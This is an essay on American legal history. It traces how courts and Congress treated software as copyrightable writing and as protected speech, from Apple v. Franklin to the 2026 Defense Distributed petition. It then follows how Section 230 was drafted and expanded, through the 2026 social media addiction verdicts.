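Congress followed the commission's majority in December 1980, though it gave the right to run and adapt a copy only to the copy's owner. The amendment defined a program as instructions for use "directly or indirectly" in a computer, which covered code that normally only a machine reads. In 1983 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, the Third Circuit, held in *Apple v. Franklin* that such code was a "literary work" even when stored in a chip. The classification was deliberate, since the commission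 had compared it with the alternatives for three years and Congress had Hersey's objection in front of it.

### Separating the writing from the machine

*Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992) began when a programmer left Computer Associates for Altai and took source code with him. He used it for about 30% of a component that let Altai's product run on different IBM operating systems. When Altai's managers found out, they had programmers who had never seen the code rewrite the copied parts. Altai paid damages for the first version and contested the claims over the rewritten one.

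The Second Circuit, the appeals court in New York, worked in three steps. It divided the program into levels, from single lines of code up to the overall purpose. At each level it threw out anything dictated by efficiency, compatibility or common practice, and anything in the public domain. Then it compared what remained, which was little, with Altai's program, and Altai won. The method keeps CONTU's promise about function, but it leaves much of what makes a program valuable without copyright protection.

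In *Lotus v. Borland* (1995), Borland had copied the 469 menu commands of the Lotus 1-2-3 spreadsheet, but none of its underlying code, so that customers could switch without relearning the commands or rewriting their macros. The federal appeals court in Boston held that the menus were a method of operation, like the buttons on a video recorder, and that copyright did not cover them. In a concurring opinion, Judge Michael Boudin wrote that applying copyright to programs was "like assembling a jigsaw puzzle whose pieces do not quite fit". The Supreme Court split four to four, which left the ruling in place but set no precedent for the rest of the country.

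The Supreme Court had another chance in *Google v. Oracle* (2021). For its Android phone system, Google had copied about 11,500 lines of Java "declaring code", the labels programmers use to call ready-made routines, and had written most of the routines itself. Oracle, which owned Java, sued in 2010 and sought billions of dollars. The Court held by six votes to two that the copying was fair use, an exception to copyright that depends on factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market. Justice Breyer's majority opinion assumed for the sake of argument, without deciding, that copyright covered the code. Justice Thomas objected in dissent that Congress had already decided to protect such code and that the majority had in effect undone that decision. His objection had some force, because the majority relied heavily on the code's functional nature to find fair use.

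Copyright, as narrowed by the courts, suited companies that made compatible products. IBM's rivals asked programmers who had not seen its code to write their own version of the personal computer's start-up software, then sold machines that ran the same programs. A patent on the same functions might have stopped them. Copyright also made free-software licences enforceable. The best known lets anyone copy and change a program, provided that anyone who distributes an altered version does so on the same terms. Under Hersey's rule, the author of a finished program would have had no copyright with which to impose that condition.

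In 1983 Japan's trade ministry proposed protecting software under a separate law with a 15-year term, but the United States objected, and Japan chose copyright in 1985. In 1994 the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property required members to protect programs as literary works, so Congress could no longer withdraw that protection without breaking a treaty. A shorter term might not have mattered much, because most programs are obsolete long before 15 years are up. From the 1980s on, courts also allowed many software patents, so a company could hold both a copyright and a patent on one product. The Supreme Court narrowed what software could be patented in 2014.

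### A book and a disk

The First Amendment forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", but a law that affects speech may still be valid. Courts review such laws under one of several levels of scrutiny. Strict scrutiny applies when a law targets speech for its content, and the government must show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Intermediate scrutiny applies when the law's purpose is unrelated to content, and the government must show that the law serves a substantial interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. If no speech is involved, courts will uphold almost any reasonable law.

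Courts are particularly hostile to prior restraints, which are rules or orders that stop people from publishing, usually by requiring permission first. A 1965 case about film censors set the conditions for a lawful licensing scheme. The censor must decide within a short, fixed time, a court must be able to review the decision promptly, and the censor must go to court to justify a ban.

In 1994, an engineer named Philip Karn asked the State Department whether export controls covered *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that printed source code for several ciphers. Officials said that anyone could export the book, but that a disk holding the same code was a munition. Karn sued, and in 1996 a federal judge in Washington upheld the decision. The judge assumed, without deciding, that source code with English comments was speech, but thought the government was trying to limit the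 use of encryption abroad, not the ideas in the code. The appeals court sent the case back after the rules changed, and never ruled on the speech question.

The exemption for print looks absurd, since a typist or a scanner could reproduce the disk from the book. But it also helped the government, because officials who wanted to suppress ideas about cryptography would probably not have exempted the textbook.

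### Bernstein and Junger

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote Snuffle, which showed how to turn a hash function into a cipher. A hash function converts any input into a short fixed-length output. The export rules covered ciphers but not hash functions, a distinction Bernstein thought foolish. Snuffle's code took up less than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything on its own.

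The State Department told Daniel Bernstein that he needed an export licence for his encryption code, for an academic paper about it and for instructions in English. After he sued, the department dropped that requirement for the paper. Control of encryption exports moved to the Commerce Department at the end of 1996, and he challenged its rules too.

Daniel Bernstein won in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), by two votes to one. The majority distinguished source code, which people write and read, from object code, the translated version that a computer runs. Cryptographers used source code as economists use graphs, to state an idea exactly and let others test it. The government argued that source code could also control a computer. Judge Betty Fletcher answered that even a little "direct functionality" did not remove the code's protection as speech, since computers would soon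 obey spoken commands as well.

The licensing scheme then failed because of its procedures. Officials could refuse a licence on grounds as broad as foreign policy, a referral to the President had no deadline, and no court could review the outcome. Judge Thomas Nelson, dissenting, called encryption source code a building tool and said most people who received it wanted to keep their messages secret, not discuss the code. He thought Bernstein might have had a good claim about his own academic work, but not one that invalidated the rules for everyone.

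The victory lasted less than five months. A majority of the Ninth Circuit's judges voted to rehear the case, and on 30 September 1999 the court withdrew the opinion in an order, *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*. The looser export rules came in January 2000, and the rehearing never took place.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, had meanwhile lost his own case over code he wanted to post for his students. Officials had cleared his textbook for export but not his programs. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed the decision. The judges compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate, and held that the First Amendment protected source code. They said a court should consider what the code does when it weighs the government's reasons for restricting it. They sent the case back to be reconsidered under the new export rules, without deciding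 whether the old or new rules were valid.

### The key to the film disc

Film studios scrambled their DVDs with a system called CSS so that only licensed players could show them. In 1999 a Norwegian teenager and others released DeCSS, a program that removed the scrambling, and the American magazine *2600* posted it on its website. Eight studios sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which bans distributing tools for getting past such protections. Eric Corley, the magazine's publisher, invoked the First Amendment in his defense.

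In *Universal v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit went further than the Ninth and held that even object code can be speech, because experienced programmers can read it. The judges reasoned that a program can be speech even though it requires a computer, just as a recipe is speech even though it requires an oven. But they disagreed with Corley that code was therefore just like a recipe. A cook has to understand a recipe and act on it, while a program like DeCSS, which they compared to a skeleton key, can run at the click of a mouse and spread worldwide within minutes.

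So the court distinguished what the program conveyed to a reader from what it did to a disc. Because Congress had targeted the second, the court applied intermediate scrutiny and found the government's interest in preventing piracy sufficient. It upheld an order barring Corley from posting the program or knowingly linking to copies elsewhere.

### One program under both rulings

Suppose a student in 1999 writes ten lines of C that work out the key to a scrambled film and save an unscrambled copy. She wants to post both the source code and a ready-to-run version.

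Under the export rules she needs a licence, because posting on the open internet counts as exporting. Following *Bernstein*, a judge asks:

- Can an official refuse at will? Yes, since "national security and foreign policy interests" covers almost anything.
- Is the rule closely tied to expression? For the source code it is, because cryptographers explain methods to each other that way. The Ninth Circuit gave no opinion on object code.
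- Does the scheme have a firm deadline and a route to court? No, so it is an unlawful prior restraint.

She may post the source code without asking permission. The judge has not decided whether Congress could ban posting it outright, and a new permission scheme with clear grounds for refusal, a short deadline and court review might well survive a legal challenge.

The studios then sue her under the 1998 Act, which has no licence and no official to refuse one. The judge follows *Corley*:

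- Does the program convey information to a person? Yes, in both versions.
- Is the ban aimed at that information? No, it applies because the program opens locked films, so intermediate scrutiny is the test.
- Is the interest substantial, and does the ban cover much more speech than it needs to? Stopping piracy is substantial, and Corley's judges thought the ban narrow enough.

She has to take the program down, even though publishing it counts as speech under both *Bernstein* and *Corley*. The rulings are easier to reconcile than their reputations suggest, because *Bernstein* concerned the government's power to require permission before publication and *Corley* concerned a ban on a tool. Her case would be much stronger if she described the method in plain English, because a reader would have to understand the description before using it to unlock anything.

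### What calling code speech did for programmers

The clearest gain is probably the part of the January 2000 export reform that freed open-source code from licensing. Most of the reform had commercial and political causes, but this provision addressed almost exactly what Bernstein and Junger had complained of, and the government had just lost *Bernstein* on appeal. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the lawsuits caused the change.

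Calling software speech gave less protection in other cases. The Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* mentions Edward Felten, a professor threatened with liability if he presented his work on breaking the protection of digital music, and Dimitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer who faced criminal charges under the Act. Earlier, the makers of Recurrence, a program that told users when to trade currency futures, had argued that their product was speech and that they need not register with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. They had told customers to follow it "with no second-guessing", and in 2000 the Second Circuit held that the First Amendment did not protect instructions meant to be followed mechanically.

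### Files for printing guns

Arms export rules came into conflict with free speech claims again over files for printing guns. In December 2012, Defense Distributed, a Texas company founded by Cody Wilson, began posting files on its website that let people make the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol, on a 3-D printer. People downloaded its files millions of times before the company removed them in May 2013, after the State Department objected that it might be exporting technical data on the Munitions List. The company sued in 2015. In 2016 a divided Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, refused to suspend the rules during the case, without deciding whether the files were speech.

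In June 2018 the government settled and agreed to allow the files to be published. Several states sued, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the change. In 2020 the government moved most civilian firearms to the Commerce Department's list, as it had moved encryption in 1996, but it kept controls on posting files ready to print a gun's main part. By then, New Jersey had made it a crime to send people in the state files that "may be used to program a three-dimensional printer" to make a gun, unless the recipients had a manufacturer's licence.

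The Third Circuit ruled on the company's challenge to that law on 12 February 2026. Its opinion, reprinted in Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), rejected the idea that all code is covered by the First Amendment. Judge Cheryl Krause thought the musical score a poor comparison, because a score has no purely functional use and some code has nothing else. She added that robbing a bank is a good way of teaching someone how to rob a bank, and nobody thinks it is protected speech. A court must look at five things:

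- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source or object code
- how people use it
- who is communicating through it, and with whom or what
- its purpose
- what, if anything, it communicates

The company lost because it listed file types in its complaint and said that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value "in the abstract". The judges could not tell which files would program a printer or what information any of them conveyed to a reader. The trial judge had offered the company a chance to add these details, but it had declined.

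Both sides have overstated the result. Bearing Arms (2026), a gun-rights site, complained that "courts across the country" had held code to be speech. That claim is common but wrong as stated. The Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion, which had said, "We do not hold that all software is expressive." The Sixth Circuit held that source code was protected but never decided whether the government could restrict it, and the Second Circuit called code speech but upheld the ban. Everytown Law, which litigates for gun control, wrote that the Third Circuit had confirmed that the Constitution lets states restrict these files. The court did not decide that question. A better-drafted complaint about the same files might have led to a ruling on whether New Jersey's reasons were good enough.

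The company now argues that the Third and Sixth Circuits disagree, and they do differ on the order of the steps. In the Sixth Circuit, the First Amendment covers published source code from the start and the government must justify its rule, but in the Third, the programmer must first show that the code expresses something. The difference matters most early in a lawsuit, when the court has few facts and a judge can dismiss the case. Two weeks after the ruling, a federal judge in Florida adopted the five factors and refused an emergency order to people who had not supplied the facts needed to apply them. For printed guns, the difference may matter less in the end, because a state could pass intermediate scrutiny by showing that the files produce untraceable weapons.

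According to the Supreme Court's docket in *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), New Jersey declined to file a response, and the justices asked for one in September. The state filed its opposition on 25 November, and in early December the Court had not yet said whether it would take the case. The petition also asks whether the lawsuit belongs in Texas or New Jersey, so the Court could take the case to settle that dispute alone, without deciding the question about code.

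## Publisher or bookseller: how Section 230 was written, 1959 to 1997

Bernstein, Junger and Corley went to court over material they had chosen to publish. An online service, by contrast, mostly carries material written by its customers. If one of them posts a damaging lie, courts or lawmakers have to decide whether the service is liable along with the author.

Defamation law, which covers false statements that harm someone's reputation, had long had rules for people who pass on other people's words. A publisher, such as a newspaper, is liable for a letter it prints as if its own staff had written it, because its editors choose what to print and can check it first. The person suing must still usually show that the paper was at least careless about the truth. A distributor, such as a bookseller, newsstand or library, is liable only if it knew or had reason to know of the defamatory statement.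 A carrier, such as a telephone company, must connect any paying customer and does not listen to the calls, so it is hardly ever liable. In 1974 New York's highest court held that a telephone company had not published a recorded message that a subscriber played to callers, even though the message's target had complained to the company.

The clearest reason for sparing booksellers comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Smith v. California* (1959), a criminal case about obscenity rather than libel. Eleazer Smith, a 72-year-old Los Angeles bookseller, was sentenced to 30 days over a pulp novel that, according to MTSU's *Smith v. California*, he had never read. The city's lawyers compared the law to food regulation, under which a shop is liable for bad food however careful it was. The Court replied that the Constitution does not protect the sale of food as it protects the sale of books. It reasoned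 that a bookseller who risked jail over any book would stock only those he had inspected, and "the bookseller's burden would become the public's burden". The justices declined to say how much a bookseller must know before a state may punish him.

### A newsletter and a message board

In 1991 a federal judge in New York applied these categories to an online service. CompuServe sold access to thousands of information sources and more than 150 forums. An outside firm ran its Journalism Forum, and a second firm supplied the forum with Rumorville, a daily gossip newsletter about broadcasting. The makers of a rival newsletter sued CompuServe because Rumorville had called theirs a "new start-up scam".

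In *Cubby v. CompuServe*, the judge compared CompuServe to a library (the law-course page *Too Much Speech or Not Enough?* reprints much of the opinion). The newsletter Rumorville went straight from its publisher to subscribers, and CompuServe had no chance to read it first. The judge therefore applied the bookseller's rule, and CompuServe won because the plaintiffs had no evidence that it knew or should have known what the newsletter contained. Mike Godwin, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, wrote at the time that the decision did not bind other courts but might become a model because it was the first to deal directly with the question.

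Prodigy, a joint venture of IBM and Sears with about two million subscribers, marketed itself as the family service. In October 1994 an anonymous user of its Money Talk board accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud and called it a "cult of brokers who either lie for a living or get fired". The firm and its president, Daniel Porush, sued. They pointed out that Prodigy had content guidelines, software that screened messages for offensive words, and "Board Leaders" who could delete posts. One of its managers had compared it in print to a responsible newspaper. Prodigy answered that users posted 60,000 messages a day, too many to review by hand.

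On 24 May 1995 Justice Stuart Ain, a New York trial judge, held that Prodigy was a publisher. Computer underground Digest (1995), an online newsletter, printed his opinion in full a week later. Ain agreed that message boards should generally be treated like bookshops, but thought Prodigy had given up that status by its "conscious choice, to gain the benefits of editorial control". He did not expect other services to abandon moderation, because he thought customers who wanted a family service would pay enough to cover the added risk.

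Ain's ruling did not settle whether Prodigy was liable. MediaLawLetter (1995) reported that a trial would still have to determine whether the statements were false and whether Prodigy had taken enough care. Quartz (2026) is therefore wrong to say that the ruling made Prodigy "liable for every message it failed to catch". The case never went to trial, and a *New York Times* headline listed by the Digital Media Law Project says that the firm dropped the suit after Prodigy apologised. Porush later pleaded guilty to securities fraud, so the anonymous user seems to have been roughly right.

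### The same post on two services

Suppose a user falsely writes that a named builder installs stolen boilers. One service never edits or deletes its customers' messages. Another deletes abusive messages, and that morning it removed fifty others but missed this one.

Until the builder complains, the law treats the first service like a bookseller who has not read the book, so it is not liable to him. It treats the second like a newspaper that printed the claim, so he can sue if he can show that the service was careless. When he writes to both the next day, the first service also learns of the message and must delete it or risk being sued too.

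So the rulings treat the two services differently only before a complaint, but that is when a service with thousands of daily messages is most exposed. It can't practically read them all, so the easy way to limit its liability is to get rid of its moderators. The bookseller's rule also discourages reading posts, though less strongly, since an employee who reads the boards may give the service "reason to know".

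It is unclear whether services would have stopped moderating. Other courts did not have to follow a Nassau County trial judge's ruling, and Congress changed the law within nine months, before Ain's guess about the market could be properly tested.

### A clause in an indecency law

Christopher Cox, a Republican congressman from California, read about the Prodigy ruling in the news. He writes that no company or lobbyist had contacted him (Cox 2020). He and Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon, had recently agreed over lunch to look for a subject so new that their parties had not yet taken sides.

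In June 1995 the Senate had already voted 84 to 16 for Senator James Exon's plan to make it a crime to put "indecent" material online where children could see it. Exon had lobbied his colleagues by showing them a blue folder of pornography he had collected from the web. Cox and Wyden wrote their measure as the alternative. Under it, authors would stay responsible for what they wrote, services would be free to moderate, and parents would get better filters. The House adopted it in August, 420 to 4.

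Both measures were attached to a huge rewrite of telecommunications law. Few senators wanted to explain why they had reversed a vote against pornography, so the negotiators kept both. The *Communications Decency Act* (1996) is one title of the resulting statute. The crimes Exon proposed are in section 502, and the Cox-Wyden clause is in section 509, which added a new Section 230 to the Communications Act of 1934. People therefore still call the clause "Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act", although it was meant to defeat Exon's proposal.

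Some critics argue that the two measures were halves of one bargain, with immunity for services in exchange for tough rules on indecency, and that the immunity makes little sense alone. Cox calls this a myth. He has a stake in the question, and his description of the compromise as "logrolling at its best" concedes that there was some kind of trade. But the votes he describes suggest that the two chambers made the trade for convenience, since the House had backed his clause almost unanimously without Exon's indecency rules.

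The Supreme Court struck down the indecency provisions in *Reno v. ACLU* on 26 June 1997 because they suppressed speech that adults had a right to send and receive. Section 230 survived because the plaintiffs had not challenged it. It was also now part of the 1934 Act, which has a clause that keeps the rest of the Act in force when a court invalidates one part.

### What the words do

The operative text of Section 230, titled *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* in the U.S. Code, is short, and three provisions matter most.

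Subsection (c)(1) bars courts from treating an online service or its users as the "publisher or speaker" of information that comes from "another information content provider". It rules out that category for online services without assigning them to another. It reverses the Prodigy ruling, since an anonymous user had written the posts, and it applies whether or not the service moderates. It also protects users, such as someone who forwards another person's message.

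Subsection (c)(2) covers the opposite complaint, from someone whose post was removed. It bars civil liability for "any action voluntarily taken in good faith" to restrict material that the service considers obscene, harassing "or otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects that material from a government ban.

Subsection (f)(3) defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. That includes the author of a post and any service that writes the post or helps to write it, so (c)(1) does not protect the service for its own contribution. The word "development" is vague, and courts have argued about how far it reaches.

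The section leaves federal criminal law and intellectual property law alone, but it preempts state law that conflicts with it.

### Kenneth Zeran's telephone

On 25 April 1995, six days after the bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City, someone posted an advertisement on an America Online (AOL) message board for T-shirts with jokes about the attack, with instructions to call a Seattle number and ask for Ken. It was the home number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with the advertisement. Zeran could not change the number because he ran his business from it. AOL promised to remove the post but refused to publish a retraction, and new advertisements appeared over the next four days. By 30 April he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. After a radio station in Oklahoma City read the advertisement on air, the death threats multiplied.

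Zeran sued AOL for removing the posts too slowly, refusing to post a retraction and failing to screen out later posts. He argued that Section 230 stopped courts from treating AOL as a publisher but did not mention distributors, such as booksellers, who are liable if they know that what they sell is defamatory. Because he had called AOL about the posts, he argued, it was liable as a distributor.

In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), Chief Judge Wilkinson rejected the argument that an online service could still be liable as a distributor once it had notice of a defamatory message. He was writing for the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia. He reasoned that nobody can be liable for defamation without having published something. In his view, a distributor is therefore a kind of publisher that the law holds to a more lenient standard, and Section 230's ban on treating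 a service as a publisher covers both. Notice did not change this, because a service that receives a complaint has to decide whether to leave the message up or withdraw it, which is what publishers do.

Each complaint, he wrote, would require a quick investigation and a legal judgment about whether the message was defamatory. Because a service would be liable for leaving a message up but never for taking it down, it would tend to take it down, true or not. Anyone who disliked a post could "notify" the service at no cost. A service that searched its boards for abuse would only learn of more messages it could be sued over.

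### Did Congress mean to free the bookseller?

FindLaw's *Zeran v. AOL* argues that the Fourth Circuit was wrong and that its opinion was more sweeping and less carefully thought out than the trial judge's, which had reached the same result. There are good reasons to think Congress left the bookseller's rule in place. Courts presume that a statute keeps older judge-made rules unless Congress addresses the issue. The House and Senate negotiators wrote in their report that they wanted to overrule the Prodigy decision and others like it, and they did not mention the CompuServe decision. Cox said he wanted to spare websites from monitoring everything their users write, but that does not require immunity after a complaint, because booksellers never had to monitor their stock.

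Justice Clarence Thomas also argued in 2020 that Congress was evidently willing to base liability on knowledge, because Exon's section of the same Act punished people who "knowingly" displayed forbidden material to children, even if someone else had created it. The best answer is that Section 230 expressly leaves federal criminal law unaffected, so Congress could consistently have wanted prosecutors to pursue services that knew of a crime and private plaintiffs to sue the author.

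The critics probably have the better case on the wording. Congress was responding to Judge Ain's finding that Prodigy was "a publisher rather than a distributor", a phrase that makes little sense if every distributor is a publisher. Wilkinson replied that Ain was only describing two standards within one larger class, which is possible but strained. Wilkinson's practical argument is stronger, though not conclusive. In 1998 the Digital Millennium Copyright Act gave copyright owners something close to the rule Zeran wanted, and services have kept operating under it, though it gives them the same reason to remove material before checking the complaint. Zeran's case was also an easy one, since AOL had already agreed to take the first post down.

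The Supreme Court declined to hear Zeran's appeal in 1998, according to *Zeran v. America Online, Inc* in EFF's Internet Law Treatise, and other courts almost universally adopted the Fourth Circuit's reading of Section 230.

### Design and chance

Ain chose the publisher label deliberately, after comparing the publisher with the bookseller, and Congress deliberately removed it, rejecting his decision by name. Congress also considered the carrier, since Exon's section includes a provision that nothing in it treats online services as common carriers. The loss of the bookseller's rule comes closest to an accident, because neither the Act nor the negotiators' report mentions distributors, and judges had to decide how the Act applied to them.

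Chance played a larger part in the timing. Ain ruled three weeks before the Senate voted on Exon's amendment, while Congress was making its first major revision of telecommunications law in sixty years. A libel bill from two members would have had a much harder time passing on its own. Zeran sued the radio station on 4 January 1996, five weeks before Section 230 took effect, but did not sue AOL until 23 April. Because he filed that suit afterwards, the Fourth Circuit applied the new law. If he had sued both in January, the first appellate ruling on notice might have come from another court, on different facts.

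Congress also put Section 230 in the part of the 1934 Act that deals with common carriers, apparently for drafting reasons, but the section imposes none of a carrier's duties. As the Fourth Circuit read it, Section 230 gave online services both a newspaper's freedom to refuse material and protection close to a telephone company's, a combination that none of the older categories had offered.

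## What Section 230 came to cover, 1998 to 2026

Kenneth Zeran sued over defamation, but the Fourth Circuit's reasoning applied much more broadly. The court held that deciding whether to keep or remove a user's post is a publisher's work. Under that reasoning, Section 230 bars any lawsuit that would hold an online service liable for the decision, even if the claim is for negligence or a defective product.

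In 1998 a federal judge in Washington applied Section 230 to a service that had paid for the content at issue. AOL gave the gossip writer Matt Drudge $3,000 a month and promoted his column, which had falsely reported that the White House aide Sidney Blumenthal had a history of beating his wife. The judge wrote that he would have sided with Blumenthal if the law had allowed it, but he ruled for AOL. Ten years later the Fifth Circuit extended the immunity to a negligence claim. A 13-year-old girl had told MySpace, a social network, that she was 18, and a man she met through it later assaulted her. Her family argued that MySpace should have checked ages. The court thought this was another way of holding the site liable for what its users had said to each other.

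Recent cases have moved even further from libel. A user of Grindr, a dating app for adults that does not verify ages, sued for negligence and failure to warn after four men attacked him. According to PYMNTS, the courts held that Section 230 barred his claims. Robertson (2025) reported in *US Supreme Court leaves intact Section 230 immunity for false e-commerce listings* that a cartridge maker lost its case against Amazon over other sellers' false product descriptions. In South Carolina, the daughter of a man killed in the 2015 Charleston church shooting argued that Facebook's algorithms had radicalised the gunman. The trial judge, quoted in Reason (2025), replied that weighing the internet's benefits against such harms was "quintessentially the function of Congress, not the courts". The Supreme Court declined to hear all three appeals.

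Judges rather than Congress widened the immunity this far. The Ninth Circuit conceded that Section 230 "shelters more activity than Congress envisioned it would" (quoted in SCOTUSblog's *Court agrees to hear nine new cases*).

### Helping to write the post

The limit on Section 230 that courts use most comes from the vague word "development" in the definition of an information content provider. A broad reading of the word would cover almost every website, since nearly all of them help people publish. The Ninth Circuit chose a narrower meaning in a 2008 case about Roommates.com, which matched people looking for shared housing.

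To join, users had to pick answers from menus about their sex, sexual orientation and whether they would bring children, and then choose what they would accept in a housemate. The site used the answers to decide who saw which listings. It also offered a blank box for additional comments. Fair-housing groups sued, arguing that a website should not be able to ask questions that an estate agent could not lawfully ask.

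By eight votes to three, the court held that the site had helped to develop the answers users chose from menus, because it required those answers and filtered by them. It was immune for the comments, where it had asked for nothing in particular. The test was whether a service "contributes materially to the alleged illegality". Deleting the "not" from "he did not steal the painting" meets that test, while correcting the spelling of a libel does not. In 2012 the same court decided that fair-housing law did not cover the choice of a housemate, so the questions had been lawful, but courts kept using the test.

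Courts still disagree about what counts as a material contribution. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* covers about 30 rulings, mostly from 2025. Goldman, who wrote it, is a law professor who defends a broad immunity, and he objects to several of the rulings. In one of these, the Second Circuit let the government sue EZ Lynk, which runs a kind of app store for car software, over programs that switch off emission controls. The complaint alleged that the company had recruited the programs' makers and worked with them on testing. Goldman responds that every app store tests and reviews what it sells. That is true, but most don't seek out the makers of illegal products.

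The same roundup covers two rulings on Airbnb, issued less than two weeks apart. New Orleans required the company to check that a property was registered before taking a booking, and a judge there held that the rule governed Airbnb as a booking agent, not as a publisher. Clark County, Nevada, required it to verify and monitor listings and deactivate some of them, and a judge held that this was a publisher's work. The New Orleans ordinance differed in letting Airbnb leave unlawful listings up as long as it took no fee for them, but the company would probably respond to both ordinances by removing listings.

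### Claims about the product

In 2017 three young men died in Wisconsin when their car hit a tree at about 113 miles an hour. Shortly before the crash, one of them opened Snapchat, a messaging app with a "speed filter" that printed the user's speed on a photo. Their parents said that many young users believed the app would reward them for passing 100 miles an hour, and that its maker, Snap, knew this.

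In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) the Ninth Circuit let the parents sue because Snap, like anyone who makes a product, had a duty to make it reasonably safe. Snap could have met that duty by removing the filter, without reading or deleting any messages. The filter was also Snap's own work, whereas the parents could not have sued Snap for passing on somebody else's photo.

Failure-to-warn claims work similarly. In 2016 the same court allowed a suit against the owner of Model Mayhem, a networking site for models. The owner had allegedly learned from an outside source that two men were using the site to find women to drug and rape, and had told nobody. A warning would not have required the owner to change or monitor anything members wrote. Grindr won its case because the claims were based on what users had said to one another on the app.

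Lawyers therefore have a strong reason to attribute an injury to a feature. This is sometimes accurate, as with the speed filter, but many features of a social network exist to show people other people's posts.

### Whose words a recommendation is

Recommendation algorithms are the hardest of these features. The Second Circuit held in 2019 that Facebook was immune from liability for suggesting content from Hamas, reasoning that publishers have always arranged material for readers. The Supreme Court took up the question in *Gonzalez v. Google*, in which the family of an American woman killed in the 2015 Paris attacks argued that YouTube had helped the Islamic State recruit by recommending its videos.

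On 18 May 2023 the Court decided a companion case against Twitter without relying on Section 230. It held unanimously that a company does not aid an attack by running a general-purpose platform that terrorists also use and letting its algorithm treat their posts like anyone else's. That left the Gonzalez family with little or no claim, so the Court declined to address Section 230 in a three-page unsigned opinion. The platforms would have escaped liability even without the immunity, which suggests that much of its value may lie in ending weak lawsuits early and cheaply.

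The Third Circuit ruled the other way in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). Nylah Anderson, aged ten, died after TikTok's feed showed her a video of a "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. A few weeks before the ruling, the Supreme Court had written in *Moody v. NetChoice* that a platform that selects and arranges others' posts can be engaging in its own expression, which the First Amendment protects. The Third Circuit reasoned that if the selection is TikTok's own expression, it is not "information provided by another", so Section 230 does not cover it. The judges noted that the result might have been different if Anderson had searched for the video.

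A serious objection to this is that a newspaper expresses something by choosing which letters to print, but somebody else still wrote the letters. Congress passed the clause to protect Prodigy, which also made choices about its boards. The statute's definitions also mention software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content". But Prodigy was deleting insults, while TikTok sent a particular video to a particular child who had not asked for it, and nobody in 1996 was considering that.

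AEI's *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230* criticises the Third Circuit's approach and reports that two Ninth Circuit judges, Berzon and Nelson, have since written opinions open to a similar one. The Fourth Circuit sided with the platforms in the Charleston case, so the circuits are split. Knight Institute's *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) describes a case before New York's highest court that raises the same question. In it, survivors and relatives of those killed in the 2022 supermarket shooting in Buffalo say that social media recommendations radicalised the gunman.

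### The design cases of 2026

By 2026 nearly every state and thousands of families and school districts had sued social media companies, alleging that the companies designed their products to addict children. A 20-year-old woman known as KGM brought the first case to reach a jury, in Los Angeles. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) describes how her lawyers avoided Section 230 by attacking infinite scroll, constant notifications, autoplaying video and beauty filters, which they said made the apps a "digital casino". Snap and TikTok settled before the trial.

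On 25 March the jury found against Meta and YouTube. It awarded $3 million in compensation, plus punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube, according to Mealey's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026). Good Morning America (2026) reported that a day earlier a New Mexico jury had imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta in a case that also concerned child sexual exploitation.

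In June the Los Angeles judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. According to The American Bazaar's *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit* (2026), her reasons were that Section 230 does not address a company's design choices and that she had repeatedly told the jurors not to consider content. It is unclear whether jurors can ignore content when judging a feed made of other people's videos. Both companies had appealed by mid-July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

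The rulings by state supreme courts matter more as precedent. Nevada's supreme court adopted the reasoning of *Lemmon* in a case against TikTok, and in April 2026 it applied the same rule to Meta. *Addiction Lawsuit Against TikTok Can Proceed in Nevada* (Goldman, 2025) criticises the TikTok decision. On 10 April 2026 the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts let the state's suit over Instagram go ahead. Meta had argued that a publisher decides how, when, for how long and to whom it shows something, so a suit over any of those choices treats it as a publisher. The court accepted that some precedent supported this. But as *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) explains, the court relied on the old law of defamation, under which a publisher is liable for harm done by somebody else's words. The state's claims concerned harm done by Instagram's features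 and by Meta's own statements about keeping out young children, so the court held that Section 230 did not apply.

This reading is close to Congress's purpose in 1996 but far from how most courts have read the statute. The Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230* (2026) suggests that it may leave the immunity with no force in Massachusetts.

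Meta asked the U.S. Supreme Court to review both states' rulings. In its Nevada petition, Meta counts eight courts on its side and four against. The Nevada judges had held that the design features were Meta's own choices, which put them outside Section 230, and that they were too inexpressive for the First Amendment to protect. Meta argues that both conclusions are wrong and that they contradict each other. But both could be right, because a company's own act need not be speech. Snap's speed filter is an example. Meta's argument is stronger against a claim about what the feed selects, since under *Moody* that selection may well be expression.

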